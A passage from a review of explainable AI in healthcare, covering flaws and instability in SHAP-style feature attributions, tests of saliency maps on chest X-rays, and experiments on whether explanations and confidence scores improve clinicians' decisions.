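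Finding out whether the model is sensitive to a feature at all takes more runs, because the output might change only at some values. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, with both measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Their formula gives five random changes of up to 0.05 a 92% chance of revealing a feature that can move the output by at least 0.01, with no risk of a false alarm. For ten features that change together, they estimate that a 90% chance takes about 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so all 97 features of eCARTv5 would take about 10³⁹.

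A boosted-tree model's score can jump, so there is no such limit on how fast it changes, but the effect of a single feature can be computed exactly. If her other features stay fixed, the score can change only at the lactate values where some tree splits. Testing one value in each interval these splits create shows how the model would score her at any lactate level. A curve of risk against lactate would tell the nurse more about the model than a bar does.

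### A score of zero for the deciding feature

Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues have attacked Shapley values from another direction, with models so small that anyone can see what determines the output. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two features. Converted to risks for the patient on the ward, it looks like this:

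| | Normal breathing | Fast breathing |
|---|---|---|
| Normal lactate | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| High lactate | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The patient has both signs, so her score is 0.30. Once her lactate is high, her breathing makes no difference. If the four combinations are equally common, the average output is 0.25, and the Shapley values come out as follows:

- If lactate enters first, the average goes from 0.25 to 0.30, a contribution of +0.05. If it enters after fast breathing, the average goes from 0.35 to 0.30, a contribution of −0.05. Lactate's Shapley value is therefore 0.
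- If breathing enters first, the average goes from 0.25 to 0.35, a contribution of +0.10. If it enters after high lactate, nothing changes. Breathing's Shapley value is therefore 0.05.

SHAP gives all the credit for her score to a feature that has no effect on it, and none to the feature that determines it. Létoffé and colleagues give further examples with continuous features and smoothly changing outputs, so the problem isn't limited to yes-or-no features. They want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP.

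That goes too far if the conclusions were about differences from an average. Fast breathing raises the expected score in this model when nothing else is known about the patient, and Shapley values include that effect. The scores are misleading only by Létoffé and colleagues' standard, under which a feature deserves credit if and only if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. But a nurse who reads "lactate 0" would probably conclude, wrongly, that lactate had nothing to do with the 0.30.

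Their alternative keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value it divides. The value v(S) becomes 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are, and 0 otherwise. High lactate guarantees the 0.30 and fast breathing doesn't, so lactate now gets 1 and breathing gets 0. The result also depends on the exact question. If the nurse asks only whether an alert goes out, fast breathing guarantees that too, since both scores in its column are above 0.20, and each sign gets 0.5.

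A guarantee has to hold for every combination of the remaining features, so checking it takes a lot of computation. Fast algorithms exist for some kinds of model, but for others the problem is computationally hard, and nobody has found a fast way to compute the new scores exactly. The team's software, nuSHAP, therefore estimates the scores. For complex models, it also checks the guarantee only against a sample of cases, so the guarantee may fail for the next patient. In tests on 11 datasets, nuSHAP took between 1.5 and 49 seconds on average, compared with up to 281 seconds for SHAP.

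The two tools often differ on which features matter most. On a scale where 1 means the same top features in the same order, their agreement averaged 0.84 for a simple dataset about iris flowers and 0 for images of handwritten digits.

### Rankings that change after retraining

Lactate and breathing rate tend to rise together in sick patients. When a boosted-tree model is trained on such features, chance may decide which one it splits on first. The model then uses that feature for most of the information they share, and the other is given attribution only for what is left. A model trained with a different random seed may rely more on the other feature and predict just as well.

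Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about rankings of features by overall importance. They want a ranking to be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking matches the order of the attributions in the model it explains, a stable one is the same for every equally good model, and a complete one puts every pair of features in order. "Complete" here does not mean that attributions sum to the score. If one good model relies more on lactate and another relies more on breathing, no ranking can be all three. A stable and complete ranking must put the same one of these features ahead for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

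The paper's proof was checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments step by step. The central theorem assumes only that equally good models with opposite rankings exist. The more detailed results, such as how unequal the credit will be, rest on up to 16 further assumptions, and Lean exposed two contradictions in an early version of them. Some of these assumptions are also rough approximations. At a correlation of 0.9, the idealised formula predicts that the trees will split on the favoured feature 5.3 times as often as on the other, but the ratio in the paper's tests was between 1.3 and 2.5.

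Lean can't show how often the premise holds for real data, so Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 boosted-tree models on each, with different random seeds, and looked for correlated pairs of features that changed order in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) had at least one such pair, as did 93% of those with 20 or more features. These figures don't mean that most of a typical ranking is unreliable, because one unstable pair was enough for a dataset to count, and a dataset with many features has many pairs.

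In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of the size of cell nuclei, with a correlation of 0.98, had a flip rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance. When all 50 models used the same test patients, 23% of the 435 feature pairs were unstable. Swapping the two size measures is harmless to a reader who knows that they are nearly the same thing, but swapping lactate and breathing could change what a doctor checks first.

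The ranking of correlated features is stable if their true effects differ enough. It is unclear how much they must differ, because two of the paper's experiments conflict. With a correlation of 0.9 and the same small difference in effects, the ranking flipped 48% of the time in one experiment and never in the other.

The recommended remedy is to train at least 25 models, average their attributions, and report a tie when the average difference is small compared with its statistical error. Suppose lactate's importance exceeds breathing's by an average of 0.01 over 25 models, with a standard deviation of 0.04 between models. The error of the average difference is 0.04/√25 = 0.008. The difference is 1.25 times its error, below the usual cut-off of 1.96, so the software reports a tie. If the average difference were 0.03, lactate would rank first overall, although breathing would rank first in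 about 23% of individual models.

The main objection to averaging is that the hospital runs one model, and the nurse wants to know about that one, not about 24 others that nobody uses. The average could show a tie even when the installed model relies almost entirely on lactate. Caraker and colleagues accept that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking and that the instability appears only when someone retrains, audits or compares models. The installed model's own attribution is therefore the better choice for explaining tonight's score.

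The theorem matters more to anyone who uses a ranking to learn about the disease, since a published list of "key predictors" may partly reflect a random seed. It also matters in lending, where income and debt-to-income ratio are often strongly correlated. Retraining a lender's model could therefore change the main reason given to a refused applicant, even if the applicant's circumstances have not changed. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues found that 28% of the main reasons changed between models.

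*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) examines three sources of instability other than retraining: small errors in the inputs, redundant features and gradual changes in the data. It measures the average change in an explanation, Δ, and converts it to an index, 1/(1 + Δ), so that 1 means no change. The paper reports that SHAP and gradient-based methods were often unstable in tests that included brain recordings and Norwegian electricity demand. Some general measures of statistical dependence scored better, but they don't explain individual cases. A high score is not enough to recommend a method, since an explanation that never changes would score 1. Explanations also ought to change if the model now works differently, which can lower the score without any fault in the method.

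### Disagreement and manipulation

Attribution methods can also disagree about the same model and the same patient. An early study, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), compared six methods on eight models and four datasets and found that they often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them.

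Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, not because any of them is wrong. This is why the Shapley value, LIME and removing the sign each gave a different number for the patient's high lactate. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also traces some misreadings to the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. That argument doesn't help a nurse who has two charts and doesn't know what each one measures.

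Disagreement between attributions is a clearer warning when they answer the same question. Kernel SHAP samples at random, so repeated runs can give different results for the same model. Caraker and colleagues repeated the calculation on one neural network and found that 11% of feature pairs had an unstable order with 50 background cases, and 4% with 200. When they retrained the network, 87% of pairs were unstable. More computation can therefore remove much of the sampling noise, but none of the variation between models.

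Another response is to train the model so that different attribution methods agree about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. This spares users the confusion of conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree without either being faithful to the model.

Someone may also manipulate an explanation. Sarpong and Commey write that attackers can produce arbitrary attribution maps while hardly changing the prediction. For tabular data, Kernel SHAP and LIME both run the model on artificial cases, many of which contain combinations of values that no real person has. A dishonest lender could add a component that recognises such cases. The system would refuse real applicants because of their postcode but apply a harmless rule based on income to artificial ones, and the attributions would describe the harmless rule. An auditor would do better to compare decisions on real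 applications that differ in little except postcode.

### Heat maps and radiologists

Researchers have tested heat maps for medical images more thoroughly than bar charts. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced a basic test that replaces some of a trained network's weights with random numbers and draws the map again. Some popular methods failed because they produced nearly the same map, which means the map can't depend on what the network learned.

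Another approach compares saliency maps with the areas that radiologists mark. Saporta and colleagues did this for chest X-rays in 2022 and found the maps less accurate than radiologists. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) tracked where radiologists looked and found that their gaze matched other radiologists' gaze more closely than Grad-CAM maps did.

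An attribution map that highlights the wrong part of an image may misdescribe the network, or it may correctly show that the network relies on something irrelevant. In *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2022) therefore don't treat doctors' markings as the true answer. They first test whether a map is truthful by removing the parts of the image that it ranks highest and measuring how much the network's performance falls. They then check whether maps look sensible when the network is right and odd when it is wrong, since doctors use them to decide whether to believe a prediction. They tested 16 methods on two tasks that combine several types of scan, and all 16 fell short on both criteria. They also warn against choosing a method because its maps please doctors, since such a method can produce convincing maps for wrong predictions.

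The most informative recent test is by Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on X-rays from one US hospital, using DenseNet-121, an established design for images, and a vision transformer, a newer type. They tested both on 25,554 X-rays from that hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were false alarms, so a good way to detect errors would have been valuable.

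For 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined 57.5% of the time with DenseNet and 38.1% with the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark one point, hit the area 88.8% of the time. The rate for the maps varied widely. DenseNet's maps located an enlarged heart 96% of the time at the original hospital, but thickening of the lung's lining only 5% of the time in Hanoi.

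Both networks passed the randomisation test. After the researchers replaced the weights of the final layer, the new maps had almost no positive correlation with the old ones. The maps therefore depended on what the networks had learned, but this didn't make them useful for finding errors.

To test that, Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest rather than the edges of the image, and used that measure to separate correct flags from false ones. They compared it with the network's margin, how far its score was above the threshold. The table shows the AUC for DenseNet.

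| Test site | Concentration of the map | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The margin, an ordinary confidence measure that requires no extra computation, did better everywhere than the concentration of the attribution maps. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet's flags were false. Keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced that to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50.3%.

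Combining the two didn't help either. A combination fitted at the original hospital raised the AUC by at most 0.011 for either network, even at the upper end of the confidence intervals, and in Hanoi it lowered DenseNet's AUC by 0.023. Flags with concentrated maps had been slightly more likely to be wrong at the original hospital, but in Hanoi they were more likely to be right. A radiologist who learned to read the maps at one hospital could therefore be misled at another.

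Part of the reason is that, in networks like DenseNet, the score for a finding is the average of the cells in an underlying map, plus a constant. A high score therefore always comes with a strong map, whether or not the finding is present. The map shows where the evidence lies, but it doesn't independently confirm the score.

This study measured by computer how concentrated the maps were on the chest, so it doesn't rule out that an experienced radiologist could notice something subtler. The results also varied somewhat by attribution method. For the transformer, the concentration of Grad-CAM maps correlated at most 0.22 with that of LIME or SHAP maps, while LIME and SHAP correlated at 0.51 to 0.62 with each other. But none of the three methods reliably identified the transformer's false alarms.

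### Attributions as leads for developers

The case for attributions is stronger when the user is a developer. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats them as one of several ways to debug and validate a model. In Epic's first sepsis model, for example, a large attribution for antibiotics would have given a developer good reason to question that predictor.

Heat maps can serve a similar purpose across many images. When Chapagai and colleagues ran DenseNet on images from Stanford, its maps became less concentrated on the chest for five of the six findings they could compare. Monitoring such changes could show a hospital that its images differ from the training data, but not that the model had become worse. In Hanoi, the maps also became less concentrated on the chest for four of ten findings, yet the network ranked patients better than at the original hospital. Its average AUC for the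 same findings was 0.893, compared with 0.829 at the original hospital.

A developer can check a suspicious attribution by changing the feature, retraining the model without it or finding out how hospitals recorded it. If the attribution was misleading, the developer has wasted some work. The nurse at two in the morning can't run any of those checks, so the same attribution has to be far more reliable before she should act on it.

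## Whether explanations improve decisions

Even if the bars on the nurse's screen described the model perfectly, they would help the patient only if the nurse made a better decision with them than with the 0.30 alone. Researchers test this by giving some people an AI's answer with an explanation and others only the answer, then comparing their decisions.

### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Many studies instead measure trust, satisfaction with an explanation, or people's confidence in their own decisions. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues define trust as an attitude, roughly the belief that a system will help in an uncertain situation, and reliance as behaviour, the extent to which the system changes what a person decides. A doctor may distrust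 a system and still follow it at the end of a long shift. People can also feel satisfied with an explanation and confident in their decision when that decision is wrong.

The accuracy of people's decisions measures their behaviour, but it can rise even when an explanation makes them worse at catching the AI's errors. Suppose doctors answer yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that is right 80% of the time, and they agree with 80% of its answers, whether right or wrong. Out of 100 cases, they accept 64 of its 80 right answers and reject 4 of its 20 wrong ones, so they get 68 right. If an explanation persuades them to agree with 90% of its answers, again whether right or wrong, they accept 72 right answers and reject 2 wrong ones, so they get 74 right. If the AI were right only 40% of the time, the same explanation would lower their score from 44 to 42.

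In general, if people agree with a share a of the answers and the AI is right with probability p, the share they get right is

ap + (1 − a)(1 − p).

Each extra percentage point of agreement with the AI changes the accuracy of people's decisions by 2p − 1 points, where p is the AI's own accuracy. This change is positive whenever p is above 0.5, so an explanation that only persuades people to agree more often will look helpful in any experiment of this kind where the AI is usually right. To find out whether people have become better judges of the advice, researchers have to report results separately for right and wrong advice.

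*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, by Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which 223 physicians reviewed X-rays with correct advice. Marks on the image explaining the advice made emergency and internal medicine doctors more accurate, but had no significant effect on radiologists. Because the advice was always correct, doctors could become more accurate just by agreeing with it more often. The experiment therefore can't show whether the marks helped the doctors judge the advice or just persuaded them to accept it.

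Appropriate reliance is harder to define for a risk score. If the patient's true risk is 0.30, the nurse is right to call the doctor, even though seven in ten such patients will not deteriorate. An experimenter who judged the nurse by the outcome would count most of her correct calls as mistakes. Most experiments therefore use questions with a known answer, such as whether a mole is cancerous, and their results are only indirect evidence about decisions on the ward.

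### The pooled evidence

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 experiments from 27 publications. Each experiment measured how often people classified cases correctly and compared separate groups, so practice in one condition could not affect results in another. Haag reports each effect as a standardised mean difference, the gap between two group averages divided by the spread of individual results.

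People who had an AI's answer and an explanation did better than people with no help, by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). Most of that benefit came from the answer, since people who also had an explanation did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people with the answer alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If individual results follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with both would beat a randomly chosen person with the answer alone about 53% of the time.

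Even the pooled effect of 0.09 may be too high. It was 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, not significantly different from zero, in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk experiments, the pooled effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Some comparison groups saw a confidence score as well as the AI's answer, so the 0.09 is not purely the effect of adding an explanation to the answer alone.

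A small average effect can result from large positive and negative effects that offset each other. Results varied between experiments, but much of the variation came from five unusual comparisons. Without those, the average effect was 0.10 and the remaining results were fairly consistent. Haag infers that the fit between the explanation and the task matters more than the type of explanation. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not measure fit.

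An effect of 0.09 is also hard to detect. An experiment with two separate groups would need about 1,900 people in each for an 80% chance of finding it. Medical studies are usually much smaller. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images, and the median number of clinicians was 10. They rated only eight of the studies at low risk of bias.

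Ud Din and colleagues report that 23 of the 34 studies that measured decisions found an improvement, but some of these improvements are relative to having no AI at all. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. Ud Din and colleagues count this as a positive result, although the 0.8 points added by the heat map were not statistically significant. They also note that when the heat maps led surgeons to change their minds, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

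More detail can even reduce accuracy. In another of the low-risk studies, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer using increasingly elaborate displays and were less accurate with the elaborate ones than with the simplest.

Ud Din and colleagues consider examples more promising than heat maps, which seems to conflict with Haag's finding that the type of explanation makes little difference. The difference is mostly in which outcomes were measured. Ud Din and colleagues' best evidence for examples is a study of 118 people, most of them not experts, that measured understanding, trust and satisfaction. The evidence on decisions comes from much smaller studies, such as one with 16 readers whose accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%.

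### Skin images: the public and doctors

The most detailed recent medical evidence comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; revised version in *Nature Medicine*, 2026). In the study, 623 members of the public tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI that was right about 10 of them. The AI's answer came with either a confidence score, a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

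On average, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI. The table shows the change for each form, in percentage points.

| What came with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each form of explanation that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, which is the pattern to expect from persuasion. Compared with the confidence score, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for a less accurate AI, the written explanation would lose its advantage once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. The extra harm was statistically significant.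 Written explanations did best in the last column, but the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant.

The written explanations mostly described real features of the image. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma. GPT-4V, which had to explain the AI's answer, pointed out that the two halves of the mole did not match. This was a plausible sign of melanoma, and a person with no medical training could not have known that it was misleading here. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone, and newer models might write more careful explanations. The similar images had a related weakness, since they all shared the AI's diagnosis and could only support it.

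The second experiment gave 153 primary care doctors a much harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph with no list of options. Without the AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. The AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. Doctors who saw the confidence score gained 25.8 points, and those who saw the written explanation gained 17.7, though this difference was not significant either. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed, whatever the form of the explanation.

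Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that expertise protects doctors from bad advice. That may be partly true, but doctors who get about one case in nine right cannot become much less accurate. If a doctor replaces a wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI, the doctor has relied on bad advice, but accuracy stays the same.

To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, the researchers also tested 320 medical students on the same photographs. They classed people as deferential if they were right only on images where the AI was right, and more students than doctors fell into this class. But someone who rejects the AI's wrong answer and then guesses wrongly also counts as deferential, so the measure partly reflects knowledge. Among the public, the deferential group was 65.8% accurate before seeing any advice, compared with 72.5% for the others.

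The written explanation did help doctors in one way, by making their confidence match their accuracy better than it did without the AI (a correlation of 0.49 instead of 0.08). For the public, it made this match worse when the AI was wrong.

Half the participants in each experiment gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and half saw the AI's answer first. Final accuracy was about the same, but among doctors who got written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first. The abstract of the *Nature Medicine* version, reproduced in Stanford University's *All Publications*, concludes only that seeing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". Asking the nurse how worried she is before showing her the score would add little work, though even one more question takes time during a night shift.

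### More confident, but not more accurate

Explanations often make people feel surer without making them more accurate. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the two effects by revealing information in three stages. They paid 27 people for right answers to puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one missing. Each person answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing either a written explanation or a heat map.

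| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With an explanation as well | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but not more confident. The explanation raised their confidence by 0.2 points on a five-point scale, which is modest but statistically significant. The change in accuracy from the second stage to the third was not statistically significant.

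Nicolson and colleagues used the same three stages with ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The AI explained its estimate by comparing parts of the image with parts of images from its training data. The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days when they saw the AI's estimate and 14.3 days when they also saw the explanation. The further improvement with the explanation was not significant. The clinicians' confidence rose slightly at each stage. Their trust in the AI did not change significantly, and if anything it fell after the explanations.

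This is one of the few studies to measure appropriate reliance directly. Suppose a fetus is 210 days old, a sonographer estimates 224 days and the AI estimates 215. The AI is closer, so the sonographer relies on it appropriately if she moves towards its estimate and under-relies if she ignores it. If the AI had estimated 230, moving towards it would have been over-reliance. By this measure, the clinicians relied appropriately on 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference.

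The measure has a drawback, because the sonographer can't know in advance which estimate is closer. The AI's average error was only 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better overall by copying it every time, even though some of those decisions would have counted as over-reliance. Their most common mistake was relying on the AI too little.

Ten participants were too few to estimate the average effect precisely. The published figures are compatible with explanations increasing the error by about four days or reducing it by nearly seven. Individual responses also varied widely. One clinician agreed with the AI on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted which clinicians these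 would be.

Dermatologists have varied in the same way. Two studies tested an AI system designed to explain its diagnoses as a dermatologist would. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) found that the explanations increased trust and confidence but did not significantly improve accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found a significant gain in accuracy, from 79.9% with the AI's answer alone to 82.7% with explanations. Of the 76 dermatologists in that study, 34 did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

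*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested AICare, the tool most like the one on the ward, with 16 kidney doctors and obstetricians. AICare shows how a patient's risk has changed over time and which features contributed most, and it gives a written recommendation. The doctors felt more confident and found the work less demanding, but their diagnoses were about as accurate as before. Less demanding work is a benefit on a busy ward, but the extra confidence could be a problem, since a nurse who feels surer without good reason may be slower to ask for a second opinion.

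Less experienced clinicians may benefit more from explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior clinicians became more accurate when an AI recommended insulin doses and explained them with a method related to the Shapley value. Senior clinicians' accuracy changed little, but both groups became more confident. The juniors may have improved simply because the recommended doses were good, rather than because of the explanations.

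Explanations can increase trust in a system without making decisions more accurate. Rosenbacke and colleagues found that explanations increased clinicians' trust in five of ten studies, had no clear effect in three, and could raise or lower it in the other two. They argue for aiming at the right amount of trust, because too much leads clinicians to accept mistakes and too little leads them to reject good advice.

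### When written reasoning helps

Two recent experiments gave more encouraging results for explanations from language models. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases with scans. One group worked alone. The other groups saw advice from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those working alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a single diagnosis.

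But GPT-4's advice was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning (right on 80% of the cases) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%), which could by itself be worth up to five points. The reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for the quality of the advice. When Spitzer and colleagues instead looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect, though this left fewer cases and excluded some where the advice mattered most.

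They suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists notice and correct GPT-4's errors, but their own figures give little support to this. When the diagnosis and the reasons were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with a single diagnosis. With the list of five, they followed the wrong first choice 80% of the time. This last result is surprising because a list of alternatives is supposed to keep doctors from settling on one answer too early, and it is a reason to test a format before assuming that it offers protection.

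The clearest success comes from outside medicine. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with advice from ChatGPT-5. They chose questions so that the advice was right 60% of the time. People who saw only ChatGPT-5's answer got 48.5% right, and those who also saw its explanation got 72.5%. The explanation increased agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. It also increased the share of wrong answers that people corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%, which persuasion alone could not have done.

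A separate experiment on the puzzles with shapes, by contrast, found no significant benefit from written explanations. People who saw them corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group. The results probably differ because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the argument, so a reader can compare each step with the text and notice where it fails. The shapes are harder to compare with a verbal description.

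Feature attributions give a ward nurse even less to check. She can confirm that the patient's lactate is 3.1, but nothing in front of her shows whether that value should add 0.125 to the model's output. An explanation that cited the trend in the patient's breathing, or a chest infection that had stopped responding to treatment, would at least give the nurse something to examine.

### Noticing that the model is wrong

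People often justify explanations as a safeguard, on the theory that a doctor who sees bad reasons will reject a bad answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with deliberately biased models, including one that rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure from patients' records and chest X-rays, and showed about half of the clinicians heat maps with the AI's predictions.

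The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. An ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps, a difference that could have been due to chance. The biased model's heat maps highlighted parts of the image with little relevance to the diagnosis, but most clinicians who saw them apparently didn't recognize the problem.

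Later studies have mostly had similar results. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment with 92 radiologists in which heat maps did not reduce reliance on wrong advice, even with numerical attributes added. Of the 51 studies in their review, only six explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the AI got wrong, and only two had clearly positive results. In one of the other four, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time on cases that the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong.

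Both studies that found a benefit changed what the clinicians had to do. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases for comparison. These designs make clinicians less likely to agree automatically, which is a sensible response to the problem of persuasion. However, the studies had only 10 and 16 clinicians, so larger trials might not confirm the benefit.

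Clinicians may pay little extra attention to an explanation when the AI's advice is unsafe. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) put 19 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a nurse. The doctors prescribed fluids and vasopressors, then saw an AI's recommended doses with four kinds of explanation, and could change their prescriptions. They glanced at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommendations were unsafe, compared with 704 when they were safe. Almost all the extra glances went to the recommendation rather than the explanations.

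The average number of glances at each explanation rose only from 75 to 94, and the study was too small to establish whether the difference was real. The doctors' ratings of how useful each explanation was did not match how much they looked at it, which is another reason to be wary of studies that ask clinicians whether an explanation helped.

### From test cases to the ward

Most of these studies used vignettes, short written cases or single images with no real patient. Vignettes let researchers control how often the AI is wrong, but they remove much of the information clinicians normally use to catch its errors. The doctors in Xu's experiment could not ask how long a rash had been there or feel whether it was raised. The nurse can look at the patient, talk to her and repeat the blood test, so vignettes may exaggerate how easily bad advice misleads people.

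These experiments may also exaggerate the benefits of explanations. A participant who judges 12 images has time to read every explanation and knows that someone is watching. A nurse may have eight patients and a dozen alerts in a night, most of them false. An experiment with a few dozen cases can't show whether she will still read the explanation after six months, or whether she will get better or worse at judging patients without it.

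Only four of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed took place in real or nearly real clinical care. In one, 45 emergency doctors received an accurate AI's readings of chest X-rays, with Grad-CAM heat maps, during routine work on COVID-19, but did not change their diagnoses. Another, at three centres, reported a significant improvement. None of the 51 studies measured whether patients did better.

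### Does a confidence score help?

A confidence score should help by showing people which answers to check. Suppose an AI is confident in half of its cases and gets 95% of those right, but gets only 65% of the other half right, so its overall accuracy is 80%. If a doctor accepts the confident answers and uses her own judgement for the rest, overall accuracy depends on how well she does on those remaining cases. If she gets 80% of them right, overall accuracy rises to 87.5%. If she gets only 60% right, it falls to 77.5%, and she would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers.

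In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had participants predict, with an AI's help, whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Showing participants the AI's confidence led them to follow its predictions more often when that confidence was high, which is a step towards appropriate reliance. Their final decisions were no more accurate, though, because they knew little that could correct the AI when it was unsure. Feature attributions had no clear effect on reliance or accuracy.

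An early study in medicine had a much better result. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) tested 302 people who diagnosed skin lesions. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when the AI gave a probability for each possible diagnosis. A single probability of cancer, or a set of similar images, brought no such improvement. Participants had to choose a diagnosis, and only the full set of probabilities gave the likelihood of each option, so the experiment shows the value of relevant advice more than that of confidence scores. The team also found that faulty advice could mislead even experts.

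Newer results are mixed. In the separate experiment on shape puzzles by Cohen and colleagues, people who saw a probability for each option got 60.5% right and corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors. These were the best figures of any group, but the differences from other kinds of AI help were not significant. On the LSAT questions, probabilities did not help. People who saw them got 47.0% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. Xu's experiments can't show whether confidence scores help, because participants who got no other explanation still saw a confidence score, so no group saw only the AI's answer.

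People may also fail to use the information in a score. After the puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues devised a rule and applied it to the results. They accepted the AI's answer if its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the person's. This would have been right 69.5% of the time, nine percentage points more than the same people managed by reading the probabilities themselves. The figure may be too high, since the rule was devised after the experiment and tested on a single group of 20 people. Still, it suggests that a hospital might gain more by deciding in advance what staff should do at each level of confidence than by showing them the number and leaving the decision to them.

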